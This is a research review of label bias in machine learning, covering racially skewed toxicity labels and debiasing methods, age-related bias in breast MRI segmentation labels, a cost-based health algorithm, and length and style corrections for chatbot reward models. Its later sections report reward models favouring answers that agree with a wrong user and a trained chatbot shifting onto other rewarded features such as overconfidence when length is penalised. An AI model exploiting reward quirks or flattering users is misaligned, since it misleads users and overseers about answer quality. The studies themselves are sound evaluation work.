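*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of tweets. In both, tweets in African American English (AAE) were much more likely to have a toxic label. The correlation between the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE and the main toxic label was 0.42 in one dataset and 0.36 in the other. This doesn't prove that the annotators made mistakes, because the people who built the datasets had searched partly for offensive terms, which could have skewed the samples.

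Sap and colleagues tested how changing only the instructions affected ratings of the same 1,351 tweets. They collected five ratings of each tweet under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third had to consider its author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the first group gave tweets in African American English (AAE) an average of 0.55 for whether they could offend anyone. The other two groups gave them an average of 0.44.

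The experiment shows that ratings depended on what annotators knew about the dialect. It doesn't establish which rating is right, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But speakers of the dialect understand many of its common phrases as harmless, so it is reasonable to treat at least part of the difference as labelling error. Models learn the pattern too. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), classifiers trained on five sets of tweets tended to flag AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates.

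### Debiasing against relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether deconfounding methods could remove this bias. They used about 86,000 tweets from one of the two datasets. Annotators had labeled 32,000 of these tweets as toxic, seeing only the text and not the profile or surrounding conversation. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. To detect toxicity, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on the annotators' labels.

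For debiased training, they used Learned-Mixin, with a bias-only model that took just the dialect estimates as input. They also tried two ways of filtering the training data, neither of which requires knowing what the shortcut is. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards the examples that most of them get right, on the theory that such examples probably contain a shortcut. DataMaps sorts examples by how a model's confidence in the recorded label develops during training, which is high for "easy" examples, low for "hard" ones, and variable for "ambiguous" ones. Each filter kept a third of the training data, with the original proportion of toxic labels.

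Finally, they changed some of the labels. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate AAE tweets into what they call white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier rated its translation as harmless, they relabelled the original as non-toxic. They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets with toxic labels, which changed about 1% of the labels in the whole dataset.

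The researchers measured bias in two ways. The first was the false-positive rate, the share of AAE test tweets labeled non-toxic that the model flagged as toxic. The second was the racial gap, the difference in how often each model flagged tweets by African American and white users. They measured this gap on 12,000 other tweets from users who had reported their race. Those tweets had no toxicity labels.

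| Training | False positives on AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
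| DataMaps, easy | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both false positives and the racial gap. Learned-Mixin barely changed either one, and it changed the racial gap less than discarding two-thirds of the data at random did. The hard subset from DataMaps lowered false positives by about three points but left the racial gap almost unchanged. AFLite narrowed the racial gap but did not change false positives.

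Filtering reduced the correlation between AAE and toxic labels from 0.41 in the original training data to 0.29 in the hard subset. Relabelling reduced it only to 0.35, yet the model trained on the relabelled data had a smaller racial gap than the one trained on the hard subset. Discarding examples can make dialect less predictive, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels that remain.

Learned-Mixin probably did little because the annotators' errors depended on more than dialect. Its bias-only model used only the probabilities of four dialects, so the main model could still learn that particular words predict a toxic label. Sap and colleagues found that some of the words most associated with toxic labels are also markers of AAE. A version of Learned-Mixin aimed at swear words had a much larger effect. It cut the false positive rate on tweets containing swear words from 65% to 44%, but overall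 accuracy on the recorded labels fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Some of that loss may have come from correct predictions on tweets whose recorded labels were wrong, and some from ignoring words that do make a tweet offensive.

### How strong is the case for relabelling?

A model changed the labels, and three of the paper's authors checked 50 of the relabelled tweets. They agreed with the new label 84% of the time on average, but with so few tweets, their agreement rate across all 954 new labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to just over 90%. At 84%, they would reject about 150 of them.

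The translation may also have removed more than dialect. One example the researchers gave GPT-3 changed "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday". A translator that learns to drop strong language could make an offensive tweet look harmless. Zhou and colleagues present the procedure as a proof of concept and warn against using it in real systems.

A larger problem is that every change relabelled an AAE tweet from toxic to non-toxic. A model trained on these labels should flag fewer AAE tweets even if the changes are wrong. The study has no control in which 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets were relabelled as non-toxic, so the evidence that the new labels are better comes mainly from the sample of 50.

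The test labels came from the same annotators as the training labels. If their usual mistake was to label harmless AAE tweets as toxic, the false-positive rate leaves those tweets out, because it covers only tweets labelled non-toxic. A model that flags one of them is even scored as correct. The relabelled model's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic tweets it found with the share of its flags that were right, fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but a model that had unlearned the annotators' mistakes would be expected to agree with their labels somewhat less.

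Using the racial gap avoids these labels but requires assuming that African American and white authors write toxic tweets equally often. Zhou and colleagues state this assumption but don't test it. If it holds, relabelling removed only about a third of the gap. The comparison may also involve few tweets. If each race's share of the sample matched its share of the original survey, about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets had African American authors, and the difference between AFLite and relabelling in that group would be about 11 tweets.

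In this study, standard debiasing left most of the bias in place on both measures, and changing a small number of labels helped more. It is uncertain how much of that improvement came from more accurate labels.

### Other tests on the same kind of data

These were 2021 models, and the related experiments are about as old. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used Zhou and colleagues' dataset and three others. It tested MinDiff, which penalises a model when its scores for harmless tweets differ between dialects. This is similar to requiring equal false-positive rates, which recovered the right detector in the example with long and short answers. Here, MinDiff was so unstable that its average F1 score on Zhou and colleagues' dataset was 0.43, compared with about 0.90 for an ordinary model.

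Lack of data may explain the failure. Annotators had labeled 84% of the AAE tweets in that dataset toxic, so by the paper's counts, the training set contained only about 160 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic. The theory in the earlier sections assumes unlimited data, and a constraint that compares groups is of little use when one group is this small.

Halevy and colleagues also tried a method that reduces the influence of particular words, and built a two-stage system. When the general model flags a tweet as toxic and a dialect model identifies it as AAE, a second classifier with extra training on AAE makes the decision. False positives on AAE fell from 22.9% for the ordinary model to 20.6% with the word-based method and 18.3% with the two-stage system. But the test set had only 17 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic, so these rates amount to averages of 3.9, 3.5 and 3.1 misclassified tweets. The bias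 remained large on a measure that ignores the labels. Even with the two-stage system, an AAE tweet was less than a fifth as likely as a standard English tweet to be classified as non-toxic.

The researchers read the 17 AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run on the combined datasets and concluded that the annotators had mislabelled six of them. The researchers called for relabelling or a new dataset.

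*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) applied adversarial training to AAE. In this method, a second classifier learns to predict the dialect from the detector's internal features, while the detector learns to make this difficult. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvements in fairness as small. The paper also notes that a detector could exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even if every annotation were perfect, so some of the gap in these experiments may come from the model rather than the annotations.

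*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025) reports a 2020 experiment with two adversarial methods on the same dataset. The dialect classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most cases, but the false positive rate for the "abusive" label on AAE tweets barely changed. It fell from 8.9% to 8.7% with one method and stayed at 8.9% with the other. An accuracy well below chance shows only that this classifier could no longer use the dialect information, which may still have been present.

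The methods appeared to work better after Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels in training. False positives for "abusive" on AAE fell from 10.7% to 8.6% with either method, but false positives for "hateful" rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with one and 3.4% with the other. The benefit also disappeared when they merged the two labels.

### Who should relabel?

None of these experiments had people relabel the training data. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators. However, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that ratings of AAE posts were associated with annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, but not with their race. Choosing annotators by race may therefore be less useful than choosing them for their knowledge of the dialect, or giving them the information that Sap and colleagues gave theirs.

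Asking a newer language model to relabel the tweets could bring the same bias back. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of messages with the same content in AAE and standard English. Eighteen of the models were more likely to call the AAE version toxic, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the test used only 20 pairs of messages. The translation step in Zhou and colleagues' procedure is an advantage here because the classifier judges a version of the tweet without the dialect.

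### Breast scans with two sets of labels

For tweets, researchers can argue about which label is right. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, had a more reliable reference. They used 1,506 breast MRI scans, each with two outlines of the tumour. Radiologists drew the gold labels, and an automatic tool, nnU-Net, produced the silver ones. To compare two outlines *A* and *B*, the researchers used the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

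Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The silver labels were less accurate for younger women. The tool produced a high-quality outline about 70% as often for patients aged 40 or under as for patients over 55.

The researchers first trained a model on gold labels, with 349 patients from each of three age groups, and scored the same predictions against both sets of labels.

| Training labels | Scored against | Young | Older | Gap |
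|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Gold | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Gold | Silver | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Silver | Gold | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Scoring against silver labels made the gap look 40% larger than it was, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. They warn that such labels could mask a disparity, but in this experiment the labels exaggerated it. They understated how well the model did on young patients, because it lost marks wherever it outlined a tumour more accurately than the tool had. A model trained on silver labels might share the tool's mistakes and gain marks for them, but the paper doesn't report that model's scores against silver labels.

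Training on silver labels instead of gold widened the gap between age groups by 66%, measured against gold labels, even with equal numbers of patients in each group. The average Dice score fell by 0.051 for young patients and 0.025 for older ones. Balancing the groups could not prevent this, because it changed the number of young patients in the training data without correcting their outlines.

Parikh and colleagues describe the result as bias amplification. That is accurate when the model is compared with the one trained on gold labels, but the evidence is mixed when it is compared with the silver labels themselves. The relative gap narrowed, since the trained model gave young patients high-quality outlines 79% as often as older patients, compared with 70% in the silver labels. However, the absolute gap grew from 8.9 to 11.5 percentage points.

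The model trained on gold labels also had a gap between age groups, so bad labels were only part of the problem. Tumours in young patients were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. Giving every age group the same number of easy and hard cases reduced the gap only from 0.040 to 0.036. In the causal account from the first section, this difference in tumours is a presentation disparity, alongside the annotation disparity in the silver labels.

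Another experiment was a weak test of whether label quality matters. The researchers replaced some gold labels with silver ones for either young or older patients, and concluded that this had no meaningful effect on the gap. But they replaced only labels where the tool had done well by both expert judgement and numerical measures, so the replacements were close to the originals.

### When cost stands in for need

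Sometimes the recorded label is accurate but measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that selects patients with complex health needs for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include barriers to care and differences in how doctors treat patients.

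Need is the true label, cost is the recorded label, and the error in the recorded label depends on race. The software didn't use race as an input, but it used diagnoses, medications and past costs, which can reflect the same racial pattern.

The predictions showed almost no racial bias when checked against costs. In the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with similar scores. Around the score at which patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

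Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only the label. They looked at who was in the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
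| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The frequently quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a separate simulation in the same paper. That simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups had equal numbers of chronic conditions.

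The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined cost with health, while keeping the inputs and training process the same, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues write that decorrelating the predictors from race "is not required". They didn't test it, but arithmetic shows that making the final score independent of race would have led to fewer Black patients being selected than even with the cost label. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so selecting both groups at the same rate would have made them about 12% of those selected. Their share was higher with the cost label because Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2.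 Selecting both groups at the same rate removes a real difference along with the labelling error, as it did in the example where long answers really were correct more often.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that this failure was a mismatch between the target and its proxy, not model bias in the conventional sense. Finding a better proxy may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that the AEquity tool could identify the least biased of the same three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

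### What each design can establish

Of these three groups, only Zhou and colleagues compared deconfounding methods with changing the labels, but they had no trusted labels to decide whether a tweet was really toxic. Parikh and colleagues could measure the harm from silver labels because they had a radiologist's outline for every scan. But they tried to reduce that harm only by balancing the data in different ways, so we can't tell from their results how a method such as Group DRO or DISCO would perform.

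Obermeyer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the label itself caused a disparity, because they changed only the label in the training process. But the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Patients with less access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the count would understate their need.

A stronger test would be to train each method on the original labels and score all of them on a sample that better-informed annotators had checked. Part of such a sample already exists for toxic language, because Sap and colleagues gave workers information about dialect and had them re-rate 1,351 tweets, some of which came from the dataset that Zhou and colleagues used.

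## Do length and style corrections for reward models face the same problem?

Developers train chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so a reward model predicts their preferences instead. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*. For each pair, a rater has chosen one answer, *y_w*, over the other, *y_l*. The usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that

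P(the rater chooses *y_w*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being chosen. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability. The rater's choice is the recorded label, and it determines which answer counts as *y_w*. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the model can fit their choices better by giving long answers higher scores.

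Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and choose the long one 800 times. A reward model that used only length would score long answers log(800/200), or 1.39 points, higher. Padding may have misled the raters. For example, the long answer might be better in only 500 pairs, with raters choosing it in all of those and in 300 of the 500 pairs where it is worse. Another possibility is that the long answer is better in exactly the 800 pairs where raters chose it, because a more detailed answer takes more words, and the raters made no mistakes.

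### Do raters reward padding or detail?

Most work on length bias assumes that padding explains much of why longer answers score higher. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias partly to human raters who favour longer answers too often, and proposes a method that makes scores uncorrelated with length. But it leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long answers.

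Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the case for detail. They split the quality of an answer *z* to a prompt *x*, as judged by annotator *e*, into two parts:

*Q_e*(*z* | *x*) ∝ *D_e*(*z* | *x*) + *H_e*(*z* | *x*)

*D* is desirability, which includes correctness, consistency and toxicity. They assume it doesn't depend on length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate using conditional entropy. *H* tends to rise with the number of words.

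Their main experiments used GPT-4 both to write the answers and to judge them. The judge preferred an original answer to the same answer repeated three times, which was much longer but added no information. It also disliked answers filled with broad, unrelated details. When the researchers asked for more or less detail, without asking for any change in desirability, the detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst. Human voters ranked them in the same order, choosing the concise versions over GPT-4's standard answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed versions 61.6% of the time.

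So GPT-4 doesn't reward length itself, and crude padding can lower a response's rating. But both parts of the formula depend on the annotator's judgement, and entropy doesn't distinguish a useful fact from a false or unnecessary one. The experiments therefore help explain what judges reward without showing that the judges are right.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take a position between the two. They treat length as partly informative, because longer answers can be more complete, but also as related to hedging and agreeing with the user. They add that there may be no single true preference to recover. When three psychiatrists rated the same answers with a shared rubric, their agreement was 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews traced some of the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks.

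### How do the corrections use preference labels?

The simplest correction is to balance the pairs by length. In the example, a developer could keep all 200 pairs where raters chose the short answer and a random 200 where they chose the long one, so that length no longer predicts the choice. If padding is the explanation, about 75 of the 400 remaining labels (19%) would be wrong, down from 30%. Among pairs where the short answer is better, most labels would now be right, so a model that could judge the content would score the short answer higher. Equal group weights had the same effect on the detector.

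RRM, which Zhao and colleagues describe as balancing the data through a causal framework, adds new pairs. Lamparth and colleagues explain that it matches prompts with answers written for other prompts and always labels the misplaced answer as the loser. Raters don't influence these labels, and a model can learn from them that a long answer isn't good if it's irrelevant. But the new pairs don't correct the labels from raters who chose a padded answer to the right question.

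ODIN gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the raters' choices while separating the two scores, and only the quality head is used afterwards. This method resembles training alongside a bias-only model, because the length head captures whatever length can explain about the choices, whether or not the raters were mistaken.

Zhao and colleagues argue that ODIN assumes too simple a relation between length and score. Their own method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's score *r* from length alone, which allows for a curved relation. Finally, the two networks take turns training, and the reward model minimises

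|ρ(*r*, *r̂*)| + *L*_BT

where *r̂* is the score predicted from length, ρ is the correlation between the two scores, and *L*_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. The penalty doesn't use preference labels, but the loss still treats each one as correct.

Information-theoretic penalties work similarly, except that they reduce mutual information, which is zero only when the score and the feature are independent. Latent-variable methods assume that hidden factors generate each text, some relevant to quality and some spurious, and they specify conditions under which one can identify the relevant factors from the data. If one of those conditions is that only quality affects raters' choices, a rater who rewards padding violates it.

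| Correction | How it treats the preference label | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing pairs by length | As true for every pair it keeps | Wrong choices remain in the data |
| RRM | As true for raters' pairs; a rule labels the added ones | Raters reward padding in relevant answers |
| Separate quality and length heads | As true, but discards what the length head explains | Quality really varies with length |
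| Correlation or information penalty | As true in the loss; the penalty ignores it | Quality really varies with length |
| Latent-variable methods | As evidence of the hidden quality factors | Spurious factors affect raters' choices |

A length penalty can even create a bias against long answers. Suppose a reward model scores good answers *G* points higher than bad ones and adds *o* points to long answers. If padding explains the 1,000 choices, half the answers of each length are good, so the average difference between long and short answers is *o*. Making the score uncorrelated with length sets *o* to zero, which is correct. If detail explains the choices, 80% of the long answers are good but only 20% of the short ones. The average difference is then 0.6*G* + *o*, and removing it requires *o* = −0.6*G*, so a good long answer would score 0.6*G* points below an equally good short one.

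Researchers often check for length bias by comparing a reward model's accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one. For an ordinary model built on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues report 80.7% accuracy when the longer answer was chosen and 56.9% when the shorter one was. FiMi-RM narrowed the gap, scoring 73.6% and 65.7%, while overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. They argue that the lower accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer answer isn't a loss of ability, because a model could score 100% on those pairs just by always choosing the longer answer.

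That argument is reasonable, but equal accuracy isn't necessarily the right target. If padding explains the 1,000 choices, a perfect reward model would match 500 of the 800 choices of the longer answer (62.5%) and all 200 choices of the shorter one. Equalising the two accuracies would make that model worse.

Zhao and colleagues also used FiMi-RM to select the best of eight answers. Its selections were 15% shorter on average than the ordinary model's and had a higher length-controlled win rate, 72.6% against 68.3%. The evidence of better quality therefore depends partly on how well the win rate corrects for length.

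### What does agreement with human votes show?

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer from the tested model *m* with one from a baseline *b*, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers *m*. In the original version, answer length affected the win rate considerably. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose.

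*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* models the judge's preference on instruction *x* as

P(judge prefers *m*) = σ(θ_*m* − θ_*b* + φ · tanh(Δ/*s*) + (ψ_*m* − ψ_*b*)γ_*x*)

The θ terms describe the two models' general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is its standard deviation. The tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters, and the final term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions. The GPT-4 Turbo range shrank to 41.9–51.6%.

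Someone can still game the method by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. Doing this raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%.

The main evidence for the correction comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena's ratings from 0.94 to 0.98 (*p* = 0.07). The paper calls the Arena a silver standard because its voters may also respond to surface features. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction, partly because people showed similar biases.

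If voters share the judge's bias, better agreement with their votes doesn't show that the bias is gone. Suppose the votes reflect quality plus *v* times length, the judge's scores reflect quality plus *j* times length, and quality and length are unrelated across models. Removing length from the judge's scores then improves agreement with the votes whenever *v* is less than about half of *j*. The rise to 0.98 therefore suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did. Voters could still be rewarding padding somewhat, or useful detail that the correction removes.

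Hu and colleagues compared the same correction with human votes on different versions of GPT-4's answers, and found that it made agreement worse.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Original AlpacaEval | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

They conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. However, the human win rates include any effect that length had on the voters, while the corrected win rates estimate what the judge would prefer at equal length. We would expect a gap between them if voters care about length for any reason, good or bad.

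Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference in the same length range, such as 200 to 400 words. Human and GPT-4 win rates then differed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. People still preferred the detailed versions (56.0%) to the concise ones (29.6%), although the difference was about half as large. Matching lengths gives humans and the judge the same comparison, but they will still agree if both make the same mistakes. A similar problem arises when AI judges share errors.

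### Holding correctness fixed

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics problems from GSM8K to test for length bias without asking raters what they prefer. Each problem was given a generated correct solution, averaging 171 words, and a generated incorrect one, averaging 184. A language model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is verbose.

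All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favoured verbose correct solutions, although it did no better than chance at the solutions' original lengths. Several newer models penalised verbosity, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect, but they didn't retrain the models without the curation, so the cause is uncertain. The arithmetic above shows how a penalty could have that effect.

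Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that uses verified correctness instead of preference labels. They recorded the reward model's internal activations *h*, the list of numbers from which it computes the score, for verbose and concise correct solutions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction *p*. They then removed that direction from every answer's activations:

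*h*_new = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

This significantly reduced the bias in both directions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same benchmark, the correlation between scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer models. A developer who judged corrections only by whether they reduced that correlation would have rejected this one for the newer model.

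The approach is harder to extend to open-ended tasks, where answers are less easy to verify. Some features of style are also easier to separate from quality than others. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing a direction for uncertainty reduced the penalty. Agreement with the user was harder to separate. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise got right. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't fix this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

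Fein and colleagues found another style bias by measuring how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with several others. Reward model scores correlated weakly with this measure, averaging about 0.1, though some correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. The test didn't hold quality fixed, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality between the models' answers.

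### When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can work on the data used to test it and still fail when the reward model is used to train a chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure reward bias substitution, in which the chatbot stops exploiting the corrected feature and relies more on another that the reward model also favours.

Their theory begins with a set of features Φ, such as length and confidence, and a learned reward *R̃*. Researchers regress *R̃* on the features in a fixed collection of answers, the audit data:

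*g* = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ*R̃*]

Each coefficient *g_i* measures how much the reward relies on feature φ_*i*. The correction, a projection operator, subtracts that feature's contribution:

*M_i*(*R̃*) = *R̃* − *g_i*φ_*i*

In the audit data, the coefficient for length is now exactly zero and the others haven't changed. But training changes which answers the chatbot gives. If π_ref is the chatbot before training, the ideal result of training on a reward *R* is

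π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β)

so answers with higher rewards become more likely, and a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it started. The features may be related differently in its answers than in the audit data.

A small example shows the idea behind their proof, which uses normally distributed features. Suppose length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in the audit data, and that only accuracy matters. The learned reward is 2 × length + confidence + accuracy, and the correction removes the length term. With β = 1 and every feature in standard units, the correction changes the trained chatbot's average confidence by −2 times the correlation between length and confidence in its answers before training. It changes average accuracy by −2 times the correlation between length and accuracy in those same answers.

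| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.8 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | Success, with more confidence as a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same audit data, learned reward and correction, but a different original chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues prove in general that no score computed from the audit data alone can distinguish the four outcomes, even if researchers know the true reward of every audit answer. These scores include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and any combination of the two.

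The problem would therefore remain even if every preference label were correct. Label errors make it worse, because researchers also need raters to judge whether the chatbot's new answers are better. If confidence impresses those raters, they may record substitution as an improvement.

A second theorem states that researchers can distinguish the outcomes if they also measure the true reward and the spurious features in the chatbot's answers, with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to measure the true reward and to list every feature that might matter. A test that tracks length, confidence and agreement with the user can rule out substitution only among those features.

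Audit scores can still be useful despite the impossibility theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well each model selected answers, and 0.61 with the results of using that model for training.

### Have published corrections passed a stronger test?

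Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish success by the survey's standard. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from retests done for the survey. Another 12 reported better results from the trained or selected answers, but didn't track a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward in trained or selected answers. None of the 30 measured whether the answers had become more confident. These are gaps in the evidence, and most of the methods may still have worked.

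One study retested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a length trend from the scores. When the researchers pooled answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But a reward model that selects the best of 64 answers only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K it rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and the accuracy of one reward model's selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

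The activation-based correction from Fein and colleagues did better overall. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models, and it improved the length-controlled win rate for four but lowered it for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful. The researchers used a single calibration strength throughout, and tuning it might have helped Huang and colleagues' method.

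### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see substitution during training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of a leading reward model. Their training method, GRPO, generated four answers to each prompt and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward included a penalty for length:

*R̃* = *R*_RM − λ × (number of tokens)/100

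They ran 600 training steps with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each setting four times. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where a model had to supply an answer and state its confidence.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
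| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest penalty, models gave shorter answers as intended, but they were wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

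Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by only 4, so most of the overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The size of that drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower, and so pushes the chatbot towards confident answers. They didn't test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence caused the change. Some of the lost accuracy could instead come from overcorrection, if the penalty discouraged words that helped the chatbot answer correctly.

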